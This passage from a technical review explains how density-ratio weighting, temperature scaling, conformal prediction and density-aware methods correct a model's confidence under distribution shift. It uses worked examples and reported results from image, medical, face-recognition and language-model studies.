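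These tests were unusually favourable to ratio weighting. Both sets came from the same collection of celebrity photographs, so they differed only in the attributes the researchers chose to unbalance. The sex of a face was also easy to tell from the image. The researchers also used Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated pictures of simple objects, which is even more controlled because its images vary in only a few known ways.

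A real reference set would probably come from different cameras, places or years than the training set. The classifier could then tell the sets apart by lighting or image quality, and the weights would favour images that resemble the reference set in those ways, regardless of which group they show. Even when the weights are right, the model learns the rarer group from few original images. Choi and colleagues note that the generated faces of that group may therefore vary less in other ways, which a count of men and women does not detect.

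The goal is also easier to reach than equal error rates. A generative model that reproduces its weighted training data produces the right mix of groups, but a classifier trained on the same weighted data can still make more mistakes on one group, as the lesion example showed.

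## Do weights keep a model's confidence accurate after a shift?

Density-ratio weights can keep a model's confidence accurate after a covariate shift if the developer knows the ratio or can estimate it from a few relevant features. They are more useful for correcting a finished model's confidence than for training the model. Weights estimated from real images or text have produced mixed results, and even small numbers of labelled examples from the deployment population have helped more.

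### Weighting the training data or the recalibration data

A developer can weight the training loss, or train the model normally and weight the data used for *recalibration*. Recalibration adjusts a trained model's confidence using labelled examples it did not train on.

Weighted training can calibrate a simple model on average in deployment, as it did for the constant prediction of 40% in the two-region example. But a large network tends to make much the same predictions whatever the weights. Recalibration largely avoids this problem, as does retraining only the last layer. The correction often has only one or two parameters, so it cannot fit every held-out example. Estimating so few parameters also takes little data, so the loss of precision from weighting matters less.

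Weighted recalibration does not require retraining the model, but each new population needs its own weights and correction. *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (2021) objects that a developer would have to repeat the procedure for every type and intensity of image corruption.

### Temperature scaling with ratio weights

A classifier usually computes a score z for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. *Temperature scaling* divides all the scores by a number T, the temperature, before the conversion:

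p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A temperature above 1 makes the model less confident, and one below 1 makes it more confident. The most probable class stays the same, so accuracy does not change. Developers normally choose the T that gives the lowest log loss on held-out examples from the training population. The weighted version has four steps:

1. Set aside labelled examples from the training population.
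2. Estimate their density-ratio weights, usually with a classifier and unlabelled deployment inputs.
3. Find the T that minimises Σ w(xᵢ) · (−log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)) over the held-out examples, where p is the model's probability for the true class.
4. Use this T for predictions in deployment.

Suppose a model that chooses between two diagnoses is always 95% confident. It is right on 95% of sharp photographs and 75% of blurred ones. Of the held-out photographs, 80% are sharp, but at a new clinic only half are. The weights are therefore 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for sharp photographs and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for blurred ones.

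| Recalibration | Temperature | Confidence | Accuracy at the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 95% | 85% |
| Unweighted | 1.27 | 91% | 85% |
| Weighted | 1.70 | 85% | 85% |

Weighting reduces the expected calibration error at the clinic to zero, but the model is still 10 points underconfident on sharp photographs and 10 points overconfident on blurred ones. No temperature can fix this, because the model gives both kinds the same scores. A correction would need more information about each photograph, such as the density of training data around it.

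### The 2020 proposals and their results

Two groups proposed weighted recalibration in 2020. Pampari and Ermon first tested it with known weights in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020). They trained networks to distinguish two classes of CIFAR-10 images and changed the mix of classes between training and deployment. When the mix went from 1:4 to 4:1, ordinary temperature scaling left an ECE of 12.4%. Weighting reduced it to 3.0%, close to the 2.7% they achieved with labelled deployment images. When the mix changed less, from 2:5 to 3:4, weighting reduced the ECE only from 0.7% to 0.5%.

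These weights depended on the class, so this was a label shift. It was also a covariate shift only to the extent that each image clearly belonged to one class. In further tests, weighting could do worse than ordinary recalibration when there were few held-out examples. Weighting did worse than no recalibration when the weights had enough random noise added to them.

Pampari and Ermon then estimated the weights for 20 transfers between real image collections, such as from product photographs to webcam pictures. They tested temperature scaling and *Platt scaling*, which fits a logistic regression to the model's outputs. Averaging the ECE over all 20 transfers gives:

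| Recalibration | Platt scaling | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| Unweighted | 14.0% | 9.6% |
| Weighted | 8.4% | 8.8% |
| Using labelled deployment data | 5.7% | 4.0% |

Weighting improved Platt scaling in 18 of the 20 transfers but temperature scaling in only 11. In 7 transfers, weighted temperature scaling left the model worse calibrated than it was without recalibration. The researchers suggest that some collections were too small, either for estimating the weights or for fitting the correction.

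They computed the weights from features that a network had learned to make similar across the two collections. In *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020), Park, Bastani and colleagues likewise combined weighted temperature scaling with features that make the populations hard to tell apart. They also applied temperature scaling to the classifier that estimates the weights, since the weights are only as accurate as its probabilities.

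Features distributed similarly across the populations keep the weights small, but they also limit what weighting can correct. If their distributions were identical, every weight would be 1 and weighting would do nothing. The shift must also be a covariate shift in these features for weighting to correct it, and matching the features' distributions does not ensure this.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* expresses uncertainty as a set of possible outcomes instead of a probability. The developer chooses how often the set should contain the true outcome, say 90% of the time. This frequency is called *coverage*, which is different from the earlier condition that training data cover every kind of deployment input.

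The method scores each held-out example by how badly its true outcome fits the model's prediction. The score might be one minus the probability the model gave that outcome. The method then finds a threshold such that about 90% of the scores are at or below it. For a new input, the set contains every outcome whose score is at or below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, the set contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 20%.

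If the held-out and new examples come from the same population, the prediction set contains the true outcome at least 90% of the time on average, however poor the model is, though a poor model produces larger sets. After a shift, the guarantee can fail because high scores may be more common in deployment.

Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, counts each held-out score in proportion to its density ratio. For a new input x, the share of held-out example i is

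w(xᵢ) / (Σⱼ w(xⱼ) + w(x))

The remaining share, w(x) / (Σⱼ w(xⱼ) + w(x)), goes to the new case, whose score is unknown and counts as infinite. The threshold is the 90th percentile of this weighted list. *KMM-CP* (2026), which estimates the weights by kernel mean matching, restates the theorem that, with the true ratio, the sets reach their target coverage in deployment under covariate shift, provided the held-out population includes every kind of deployment input.

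A very large weight on the new input can make the set useless. If the held-out weights add up to 100 and the new input has a weight of 12, its share is 12/112, or 10.7%. Its infinite score then takes up more than the top 10% of the list, so the threshold is infinite and the set contains every possible outcome.

The guarantee is also an average over possible held-out samples, so coverage with a particular sample can be lower. At a 90% target, the standard deviation of coverage between samples is roughly 1.3 percentage points for 500 equally weighted examples and 3.5 points for an effective sample size of 73. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) addresses this by clipping the weights and setting the target slightly above 90%. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) derives how much to raise the target in large samples,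 without assuming that the weights have an upper limit.

### A controlled test with a robot

In *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, Mittal and Gupta (2026) tested weighted conformal prediction on a network that predicts what a robot arm's camera will see after the arm's next movement. They used 192 recorded movements from tasks such as picking, pushing and folding. They scored each prediction by how much the predicted image differed from the actual one in a learned representation.

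The researchers made small movements more common in the held-out data and large ones more common in deployment. Prediction errors tended to grow with movement size (correlation 0.80). At the strongest shift, the true weights ranged from 0.05 to 20. The table shows coverage at a 90% target, averaged over 50 repetitions with 500 held-out examples each.

| Shift | No weights | True weights | Learned weights | Learned weights clipped at 5 | Effective sample size, learned weights |
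|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 90.2% | 90.3% | 90.3% | 500 |
| Mild | 81.6% | 90.5% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| Moderate | 69.0% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 90.8% | 175 |
| Strong | 55.0% | 91.0% | 90.9% | 83.8% | 73 |

Without weights, coverage fell to 55.0% under the strongest shift. Learned weights kept it at 90.9%, about as good as with the true weights. Clipping the weights raised the effective sample size from 73 to 125 but lowered coverage by 7 points.

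Mittal and Gupta explain this with a bound. Inaccurate weights are exactly right for some other population, and the coverage guarantee holds for that population. Coverage in the real deployment population can be lower by at most the *total variation distance* between the two populations, which is the largest difference between them in the probability of any event. At the strongest shift, this distance was 0.9% with the learned weights and 18.7% after clipping. Coverage with the learned weights is therefore guaranteed to be at least 89.1%.

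A developer would not normally know this distance, because computing it requires the true ratio. Mittal and Gupta also derived a bound from the gap between the log loss of the classifier used to estimate the weights and the lowest possible log loss. This bound is much looser and guarantees only 66.5% in the same case.

The test conditions favoured weighting. The held-out and deployment samples came from the same 192 movements, so no kind of movement was missing and the relation between inputs and outcomes could not change. Many of the test cases were exact copies of held-out ones. The classifier used only the size of the movement, the one feature the researchers had shifted, and its formula could represent the true ratio exactly. A real change in how a robot behaves could affect many features at once and lead the robot into situations absent from the old data.

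### Equal coverage across groups

Like a low ECE, 90% coverage overall can hide large differences between groups. Alpay and Alpay (2025), in *Calibrated Counterfactual Conformal Fairness (C3F)*, therefore propose computing a separate weighted threshold for each group. The weights compare the group's inputs in deployment with the same group's inputs in the held-out data. They give a lower bound on coverage for every group at once, which holds with probability 1 − δ. For a given group, coverage falls short of the target by at most

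√( (M / 2n) · ln(2G/δ) )

where n is the number of held-out examples from that group, M is an upper limit on their average squared weight, and G is the number of groups. With two groups and δ = 10%, the possible shortfalls are:

| Held-out examples from the group | M = 1 (no shift) | M = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 points | 9 points |
| 100 | 14 points | 27 points |

With 100 examples and M = 4, a 90% coverage target guarantees only 63% coverage. The shortfall depends on the number of examples divided by M, which is roughly the group's effective sample size, so the guarantee is weakest for small groups whose inputs have changed a lot.

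Even this bound may be too optimistic. The proof relies on a Hoeffding-type inequality, which normally requires a limit on the weights themselves, not just on their average square. The method also adjusts the thresholds to reduce a causal measure of unfairness, but the proof covers them only before this adjustment. Alpay and Alpay list datasets and comparison methods for an evaluation but report no results.

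Equal coverage also does not make the sets equally useful. If the model predicts poorly for one group, that group's sets may have to contain more diagnoses to reach the same coverage.

### Confidence of language-model judges

Developers often use language models to judge the answers of other models. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, asked eight such judges how likely each answer was to be correct. The questions came from eight tasks, including mathematics, programming and reading comprehension. For every ordered pair of tasks, the researchers recalibrated each judge on 24 answers from the first task and tested it on 24 from the second.

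They measured the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer was correct, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and a model that always states 50% scores 0.25.

| Recalibration | Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.414 | – |
| Platt scaling on the old task | 0.362 | 34% |
| The same with density-ratio weights | 0.362 | 34% |
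| Temperature scaling on the old task | 0.267 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling on all seven other tasks | 0.251 | 17% |
| Temperature scaling on 16 answers from the new task | 0.243 | 9% |

Weighting had no overall effect. The researchers estimated the weights from the words in the questions, and a classifier could separate most pairs of tasks perfectly. Every question from the old task looked about equally unlike the new one and so received almost the same weight. The effective sample size was 23.9 out of 24, which here meant the weights corrected nothing.

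Using sixteen labelled answers from the new task gave the best result, but it was hardly better than always answering 50%. Much of the benefit of temperature scaling may have come from making very overconfident judges less confident about everything.

Afrin and Shihab attribute the weights' failure to the lack of overlap between tasks in these features. They do not conclude that the relation between the judges' scores and correctness had changed. To check their implementation, they built artificial shifts from the judges' real scores. In a covariate shift designed so that weights would matter, learned weights improved the Brier score of Platt scaling from 0.324 to 0.256, as good a result as the true weights gave. When they instead reversed the relation between score and correctness, neither learned nor true weights helped, and all the Brier scores stayed at about 0.31.

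As in the two-region example, unlabelled data cannot reveal such a change. Afrin and Shihab proved that, in some cases, any method without labels from the new task can be wrong by 25 points or more.

A drop in accuracy on the new task is not a reliable warning either. Suppose a perfectly calibrated judge gives half of the answers a 25% chance of being correct and the other half a 75% chance. If the two success rates swap on a new task, overall accuracy stays at 50%, but every stated probability is wrong by 50 percentage points. In the real transfers, the correlation between the change in accuracy and the harm from Platt scaling was only 0.25, and it was 0.09 when a different model had written the answers.

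### Predicting whether cancer will return

In *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026) used data from six hospitals on patients who had surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. Among patients who had surgery alone, the share alive and free of cancer after five years ranged from 22% to 62% across hospitals. Part of this range is probably due to factors missing from the records, which could include differences in care or in the tumours themselves.

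The researchers trained models at one hospital and tested them at the others. They measured the average absolute difference between predicted and observed risk, which is similar to the ECE. A model trained at Johns Hopkins, where the cancer often returned, had an error below 10 points at two hospitals where the risk was similarly high, but nearly 35 points at a hospital in Graz where the risk was low.

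They then weighted the training loss towards a broader population, using averages from a *meta-analysis*, which pools the results of several studies. They sorted the training patients into eight bands of predicted risk and simulated the spread of risk in the broader population. Each patient's weight was their band's share of the simulated population divided by its share of the training set.

Among patients who had both surgery and chemotherapy, these weights improved average calibration at the other hospitals for four of the five training hospitals. Among patients who had surgery alone, either these weights or a version that also adjusted for the mix of inputs improved it for three of the five. The improvements ranged from about 5% to more than 50% and were largest where calibration had been worst. The models' ability to rank patients by risk hardly changed.

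Bertsimas and colleagues designed the weights to correct for a changed relation between inputs and outcomes. But as they describe the calculation, each weight depends only on a patient's predicted risk, which is computed from the inputs alone, so the weights cannot correct for such a change. The gains may instead arise because the mix of patients changed and the models were too simple to fit every kind of patient.

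They also suggest choosing an existing model from a hospital with a similar recurrence rate. The difference in rates had a correlation of 0.80 with calibration error for surgery alone and 0.74 for surgery with chemotherapy. Choosing a model this way requires knowing the outcomes of some patients at the new hospital. Good calibration also does not guarantee a useful model. At one low-risk hospital, the Graz model was well calibrated but predicted a risk of about 20% to 45% for nearly everyone, which gave doctors little help in deciding whom to treat.

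### Balancing over confidence levels

A developer can also balance the data across confidence levels instead of input regions. Ordinary temperature scaling depends mostly on the levels where the model makes most of its predictions, usually the high ones, so it may fit the others poorly.

Ji, Jung and colleagues (2019), in *Bin-wise Temperature Scaling (BTS)*, sorted held-out images into bins by confidence and fitted a separate temperature in each bin. One network was overconfident when its confidence was above 40% and underconfident when it was lower. A single temperature reduced its expected calibration error from 7.2% to 5.0% but made the low-confidence predictions even more underconfident. Separate temperatures reduced the error to 3.0%.

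Using a separate temperature for each bin did better than using a single temperature in 10 of 12 combinations of network and dataset when the bins had equal width, and in 11 when they held roughly equal numbers of images. Bins with few images give unstable temperatures, so the researchers also tried adding altered copies of low-confidence images. With these copies and bins holding roughly equal numbers of images, separate temperatures did better in all 12 combinations. The researchers did not test any of these methods under a distribution shift.

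Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, balanced the training examples themselves. They fine-tuned a language model to state its confidence in its answers to mathematics problems. The target for each answer was

½ · (share of 50 attempts that were correct) + ½ · (1 if this answer was correct, 0 if not)

If 30 of the 50 attempts succeeded, a correct answer had a target of 80% and a wrong one 30%. The model solved many problems every time or never, so 61% of the targets were exactly 0% or 100%. To balance the targets, the researchers drew the same number of answers for every target value.

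| | Unbalanced | Balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence at the extremes | 75.6% of answers | 14.5% of answers |
| Effective number of confidence values | 3.3 | 29.9 |
| ECE | 16.4% | 14.2% |
| Brier score | 0.166 | 0.173 |
| AUC for telling correct from wrong answers | 0.817 | 0.799 |

Balancing spread out the stated confidence but had little effect on its accuracy. ECE improved slightly, while the Brier score and AUC worsened slightly.

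In principle, balancing can even distort confidence, because the targets depend on whether each answer was correct. Suppose 49 of 50 attempts at a problem succeed, and each correct answer has a target of 99% while the wrong one has a target of 49%. The targets average 98%, which is the true success rate. If balancing makes each correct answer a twentieth as likely to enter the training set as the wrong one, the average target falls to about 85%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their proof of optimal targets applies only before balancing.

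Balancing was meant mainly to prepare the model for reinforcement learning, which can reward only the confidence values that the model produces. The balanced model was trained on mathematics. On general questions, its ECE was 25.5%, compared with 46.9% for the original model. After one form of reinforcement learning, its ECE was 18.2%, compared with 31.2% for a model that had not been fine-tuned first. These comparisons test the whole fine-tuning stage, so they do not show how much of the gain came from balancing.

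## Can density correct a model's confidence after training?

Density can make a trained model's confidence more reliable in sparse regions, where most image classifiers are overconfident. Fitting the correction requires labelled examples held out from training, but usually no data from the deployment population. Most methods don't change the model's answers, so they do little to improve accuracy for a group that the model serves badly.

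### Overconfidence in sparse regions

Xiong, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks*, examined 504 public classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They measured how densely data surround an image by its *proximity*:

D(x) = exp(−average distance from x to its 10 nearest neighbours)

The distances are between representations from the model's second-to-last layer, and the neighbours come from held-out images. Proximity is near 1 in dense regions and near 0 in sparse ones.

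Classifiers tend to be both less accurate and less confident in sparse regions, so the researchers compared images with similar confidence. They divided the images into five equal groups by proximity and kept the sparsest and the densest. They drew 10,000 images from each and paired each one with an image from the other group that had nearly the same confidence, discarding pairs that differed by more than 5 percentage points. If confidence were equally reliable in sparse and dense regions, the classifier would be equally accurate on both sides of the pairs.

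Accuracy was significantly higher on the dense side for over 80% of the models, or 72% after correcting for multiple tests. With up to 20,000 images on each side, a difference of one percentage point can be significant, so these shares do not show how large the effect is. The difference tended to be larger in more accurate models, and larger in transformers than in convolutional networks of similar accuracy.

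Overfitting may be part of the cause. Accuracy on training images exceeded accuracy on held-out images by 31.7 percentage points in the sparsest regions, but by only 0.6 points in the densest.

Temperature scaling did not noticeably reduce the problem. It gives images with the same scores the same confidence regardless of how dense the data is around each one, as with the sharp and blurred photographs earlier.

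### Errors that cancel out

Suppose half of a model's inputs lie in a sparse region, where its accuracy is 50%, and half in a dense region, where its accuracy is 90%. The model assigns 70% confidence to every input. Its overall accuracy is also 70%, so its ECE is zero, even though its confidence is 20 points too high in the sparse region and 20 points too low in the dense region.

Xiong and colleagues therefore propose a density-aware calibration error, which they call PIECE. It sorts predictions by proximity as well as confidence before taking the gaps:

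PIECE = Σ (n_bd / n) · |accuracy(b, d) − confidence(b, d)|

Here b is a confidence bin, d is a proximity bin, and n_bd is the number of predictions in both. In the example, the error is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2. This error is never lower than the ECE computed with the same confidence bins, because errors in different proximity bins no longer cancel.

The measure needs a lot of data. The researchers used 15 bins of confidence, each split into 10 bins of proximity. With 50,000 test images, each of the 150 bins holds about 333. If the true accuracy in a bin is 80%, the observed accuracy will be off by an average of 1.7 percentage points by chance. Even a perfectly calibrated model would therefore have a density-aware error above zero.

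### Correcting confidence with Bayes' rule

The correction that Xiong and colleagues propose, ProCal, estimates how likely a prediction is to be correct given both its confidence c and its proximity d. By Bayes' rule, this probability is

π · f₁(c, d) / (π · f₁(c, d) + (1 − π) · f₀(c, d))

where π is the share of held-out predictions that were correct, f₁ is the density of the pair (c, d) among correct predictions, and f₀ is its density among wrong ones.

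In the example, 70 of every 100 predictions are correct. The sparse region contains 25 of the 70 correct predictions and 25 of the 30 wrong ones. The formula gives 25/(25 + 25) = 50% for the sparse region and 45/(45 + 5) = 90% for the dense one, which are the true accuracies.

ProCal estimates f₁ and f₀ using kernel density estimation, which works well because there are only two features, however large the representation is. The distances still depend on the representation, so a network that places unfamiliar images close to familiar ones would make the correction less accurate. On one network, the extra calculations slowed prediction by about 12%.

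A second version suits calibration methods that produce only a few distinct confidence values. It sorts held-out predictions into bins by confidence and proximity, then moves each bin's confidence halfway towards its observed accuracy. In the example, this gives 60% and 80%. Moving halfway leaves some of the error but protects against noise in small bins.

The table compares ProCal with temperature scaling on two long-tailed image datasets, where many categories have few examples, and on two shifted test sets. In the first shifted set, a language model judges how pairs of sentences are related in kinds of text it did not train on. In the second, an image model trained on photographs classifies sketches.

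| Test data | ECE: no correction | ECE: temperature | ECE: ProCal | Density-aware error: no correction | Density-aware error: temperature | Density-aware error: ProCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species photographs (long-tailed) | 4.85% | 2.03% | 0.78% | 4.91% | 2.34% | 1.51% |
| Long-tailed ImageNet | 7.49% | 2.20% | 1.87% | 7.92% | 3.84% | 3.98% |
| Sentence pairs (shifted) | 2.47% | 1.70% | 1.45% | 3.54% | 3.03% | 2.78% |
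| Sketches (shifted) | 3.91% | 7.60% | 1.96% | 6.33% | 7.95% | 2.92% |

ProCal had the lowest ECE on all four, and the lowest density-aware error on three. Its advantage was largest on the sketches, where temperature scaling made calibration worse. Another standard method, a form of isotonic regression, had an ECE of only 0.28% on the sketches but a density-aware error of 4.24%, so most of its errors had cancelled out in the ECE. Adding ProCal to this method raised its ECE to 1.22% but lowered its density-aware error to 2.73%.

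Ratio-weighted recalibration needs new weights for every population, but a developer can fit ProCal once and use it on several, provided that predictions with the same confidence and proximity are correct equally often in each. This condition roughly held for photographs and sketches. It would not hold if, say, a new disease looked exactly like a familiar harmless one. Images of the new disease would have high proximity, so the correction would leave the model confident.

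*Beyond In-Domain Scenarios* (Tomani, Waseda and colleagues, 2023) also uses nearest neighbours, but measures distances in the network's hidden layers. The method made calibration more robust to shift across many networks and datasets without changing accuracy. A theoretical study, *Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance* (2025), derives a limit on the difference between dense and sparse regions for *locally calibrated* models, whose probabilities approximately match the class frequencies around each input. Local calibration is hardest to check in sparse regions, because few examples lie around each input.

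### Evidence from language models

Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues (2024), in *LMD3*, tested whether the density of training text around a question predicts how well a language model handles it. They took 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and used software to write three paraphrases of each. They then added different combinations of paraphrases and exact copies to the fine-tuning data for Llama 2 7B. A kernel density estimate computed from the text alone reliably predicted the model's accuracy, which was higher on questions with denser training data around them.

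Leaked test questions are an extreme case, and the results for natural variation in density were weaker. The researchers compared text with the 3.5 billion segments used to train another model, Pythia 6.9B. They measured *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Random training segments with closer neighbours had lower perplexity, but this trend reversed slightly when the researchers estimated density from a random sample of the training text instead of the nearest neighbours. For MMLU questions, density did not predict the perplexity of the question (p = 0.95) and was only slightly related to the perplexity of the correct answer.

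These results measure performance, so they do not show whether the models were overconfident in sparse regions. Both models are also much weaker than current ones. Xiong and colleagues provide more direct evidence from RoBERTa, an even smaller language model, which they trained to sort questions by topic. After temperature scaling, its ECE was 0.50%, but its density-aware error was 2.22%. ProCal alone lowered the density-aware error to 1.32%.

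### Multiplying the scores by density

Bui and Liu (2024), in *Density-Softmax*, use density inside the formula that converts a classifier's scores z into probabilities:

p_k = exp(ρ · z_k) / Σⱼ exp(ρ · zⱼ)

Here ρ is the density of the input's representation, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Multiplying the class scores by ρ is the same as temperature scaling with a temperature of 1/ρ, so each input gets its own temperature. If a model gives two classes scores of 3 and 0, its confidence is 95% when ρ is 1, 82% when ρ is 0.5 and 57% when ρ is 0.1. Far from the training data, ρ approaches 0 and the predicted probabilities of all classes become equal.

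The method requires some retraining, in three steps:

1. Train the network with a penalty that discourages small changes in the input from causing large changes in the representation.
2. Fit a normalising flow to the representations of the training data.
3. Retrain the last layer with its scores multiplied by the densities.

The third step matters because multiplying by ρ can lower confidence too much. A two-class model that is 80% confident and right 79% of the time is almost perfectly calibrated, but a ρ of 0.1 would lower its confidence to 53%. Retraining lets the last layer produce larger scores to compensate for typical densities.

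The table shows the ECE of an ordinary network, Density-Softmax and an *ensemble*, which averages the predictions of four separately trained networks.

| Test images | Ordinary network | Density-Softmax | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.3% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 15.3% | 6.0% | 8.7% |
| CIFAR-10, newly collected | 6.4% | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| ImageNet | 3.2% | 1.9% | 1.7% |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 10.3% | 4.2% | 4.7% |

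Density-Softmax was about as well calibrated as the ensemble on familiar images and better calibrated on shifted ones, with a quarter of the parameters. Accuracy on the corrupted CIFAR-10 images also rose from 76.1% to 79.2%, probably because of the training penalty rather than the density. In a separate test on heavily blurred images, removing the penalty lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 78.6%. Removing only the density raised the ECE on ordinary CIFAR-10 images from about 1% to 3%.

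Bui and Liu warn that the results depend on the quality of the density estimate. If the flow gave unfamiliar images a high density, as in the house-number experiments, the model would stay confident about them.

### A temperature that varies within limits

Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, limit how far density can change the temperature. Their method is for self-driving cars, which use cameras or laser scanners to detect objects such as vehicles and pedestrians. For each detected object, the temperature is

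T · (1 + γ · tanh(s · d))

Here d is the log density of the object's representation, expressed in standard deviations from the average. The developer fits T and s on held-out data. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the temperature stays between T(1 − γ) and T(1 + γ), however inaccurate the flow's density estimate is.

With T = 1.5, γ = 0.5 and s = −1, for example, an object of average density has a temperature of 1.5, so a detection with a score of 3 has a confidence of 88%. For the same score, the temperature rises to 2.2 and the confidence falls to 79% if the object's density is two standard deviations below average, while the temperature falls to 0.8 and the confidence rises to 98% if it is two standard deviations above.

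The researchers also added density to isotonic regression, which maps confidence to observed accuracy with a step function that never decreases. They tested the methods in normal conditions, under ten kinds of simulated corruption, and in Singapore after training and calibrating in Boston. The table shows the calibration error of the camera-based detector, averaged over object classes.

| Correction | Normal conditions | Corrupted images | Boston to Singapore |
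|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6% | 13.0% | 10.1% |
| Temperature | 5.3% | 10.3% | 8.5% |
| Temperature with density | 5.8% | 9.7% | 8.0% |
| Isotonic regression | 3.0% | 7.4% | 5.1% |
| Isotonic regression with density | 3.0% | 7.2% | 3.6% |

Density helped under both shifts, though mostly by less than one percentage point, and it made temperature scaling slightly worse in normal conditions. Fitting a separate correction for each class, as in the table, made more difference. On corrupted images, separate corrections lowered the error of ordinary temperature scaling from 12.3% to 10.3%, while adding density to a single shared correction lowered it to 11.4%. The classes are kinds of object, so the results do not show whether density makes calibration more even across groups of people.

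### Local density in face recognition

Brown and Russell (2026) measured results by group in *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition*. A face recognition system computes a representation of each of two photographs and accepts them as showing the same person if the representations are similar enough. The same similarity can correspond to different probabilities of a match in different regions of the representation space. On one network, standard calibration overestimated the probability of a match for Asian faces and underestimated it for white faces.

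Their density method starts with a logistic formula that converts similarity into a probability. It then fits a linear correction to the remaining errors, using three inputs: the similarity, the midpoint between the two representations, and the average distance from that midpoint to the 20 nearest midpoints in the calibration data. This distance is large in sparse regions. The method requires no ethnicity data.

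The table shows results for one network, MagFace, on pairs of faces from four ethnic groups. FairCal, an earlier method, divides the representations into 100 clusters and calibrates each separately. The linear version uses the similarity and the midpoint but not the local density. The last two rows give the gap between groups in the share of matching pairs that the system accepts, at thresholds that let through 0.1% and 1% of non-matching pairs.

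| Measure | Similarity only | FairCal | Linear version | Density version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, worst-served group | 0.941 | 0.945 | 0.948 | 0.959 |
| Brier score, worst-served group | – | 0.090 | 0.087 | 0.079 |
| ECE, all groups together | – | 1.9% | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Group gap, strict threshold | 12.0 points | 12.1 points | 7.6 points | 21.4 points |
| Group gap, looser threshold | 10.7 points | 10.7 points | 8.5 points | 8.9 points |

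The density version was best at telling matches from non-matches in the worst-served group. This helps explain its better Brier score, which measures that separation as well as calibration. But its ECE was more than twice FairCal's, and it nearly doubled the group gap at the strict threshold. That gap also widened on the two other main networks, from about 10 points to 18 and 16. These estimates are noisy because each test used only about 1,200 non-matching pairs per group, of which one or two would pass the threshold.

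Unlike temperature scaling, this correction raises AUC by changing which pairs rank highest. Density accounted for much of the gain on some networks. On one version of an older network, FaceNet, adding only local density to similarity raised the worst-served group's AUC from 0.812 to 0.864, and the full method raised it to 0.881. On two other collections of faces, adding only density changed the worst-served group's AUC by less than 0.001 in all six tests.

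The correction also depends on having enough labelled examples in the sparse region. When Brown and Russell removed 95% of the African pairs from the calibration data, the density method's Brier score for that group worsened from 0.075 to 0.088, while the simple logistic formula's score stayed at about 0.075. Local density can show that a pair lies in an unusual region, but a developer needs outcomes from that region to learn how far off the model's confidence is.

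### Calibrating over many overlapping groups

*Multicalibration* applies the same idea to any groups a developer chooses, instead of bands of density. Within each group, at every predicted probability, the average outcome must be close to the prediction. The groups may overlap; for example, they could be women, people over 60 and patients from one clinic.

A typical multicalibration algorithm searches for a group and a prediction level where the average outcome differs from the prediction by more than some tolerance, then shifts those predictions to close the gap. The shift may disturb the calibration of an overlapping group, so the algorithm repeats the search until no gap exceeds the tolerance. Xiong and colleagues describe ProCal as a form of multicalibration in which proximity defines the groups.

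Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, connected this fairness technique to distribution shift. They wanted to estimate an average outcome, such as the rate of a disease, in populations that were unknown when they trained the model. With a density ratio w(x), covariate shift and coverage, the error of a predictor f in estimating the deployment average is

average over the training population of w(x) · (y − f(x))

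Suppose the collection includes w as a "group" in which people count to different degrees. Multicalibration then keeps this average below the tolerance, so the estimate is nearly right. A single predictor can therefore serve every population whose ratio is in the collection, even if the developer doesn't know which ratio will apply.

In the two-region example, the constant prediction of 24% is calibrated on the training population but too low for the evenly split one. If A and B are both in the collection, the predictor must predict 20% in A and 60% in B. Averaging these predictions over a new population's inputs then gives the right answer for any mix of A and B.

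The guarantee has several conditions:

- Covariate shift and coverage must hold, as for ratio weighting.
- The ratio must be in the collection or close to it. *HappyMap* (2023) describes the general guarantee as accuracy competitive with the best weighting function in the collection. For yes-or-no outcomes, if the nearest function differs from the true ratio by 0.05 on average, the error can grow by up to 0.05.
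- There must be enough labelled data for every function in the collection, especially for ratios with very large values.

*Multi-CATE* (2024) makes clear that the guarantee also concerns the average outcome, not the accuracy of individual predictions. To keep a particular group calibrated in deployment, the collection must be enlarged to also cover that group combined with the ratio. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) gives conditions under which multicalibration itself carries over to a new population. It also cites research in which multicalibrated predictors matched, and often outperformed, standard ratio weighting, both overall and within subgroups.

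### What changes for a badly served group

More accurate probabilities can change decisions even when the model's answers stay the same. Xiong and colleagues describe a hypothetical dark-skinned patient who has a 40% risk of skin cancer, which a model estimates at only 2%. Correcting the estimate to 40% would leave "healthy" as the more likely answer, so the model's accuracy would not change. But a doctor who orders a biopsy whenever the risk is above 10% would now order one.

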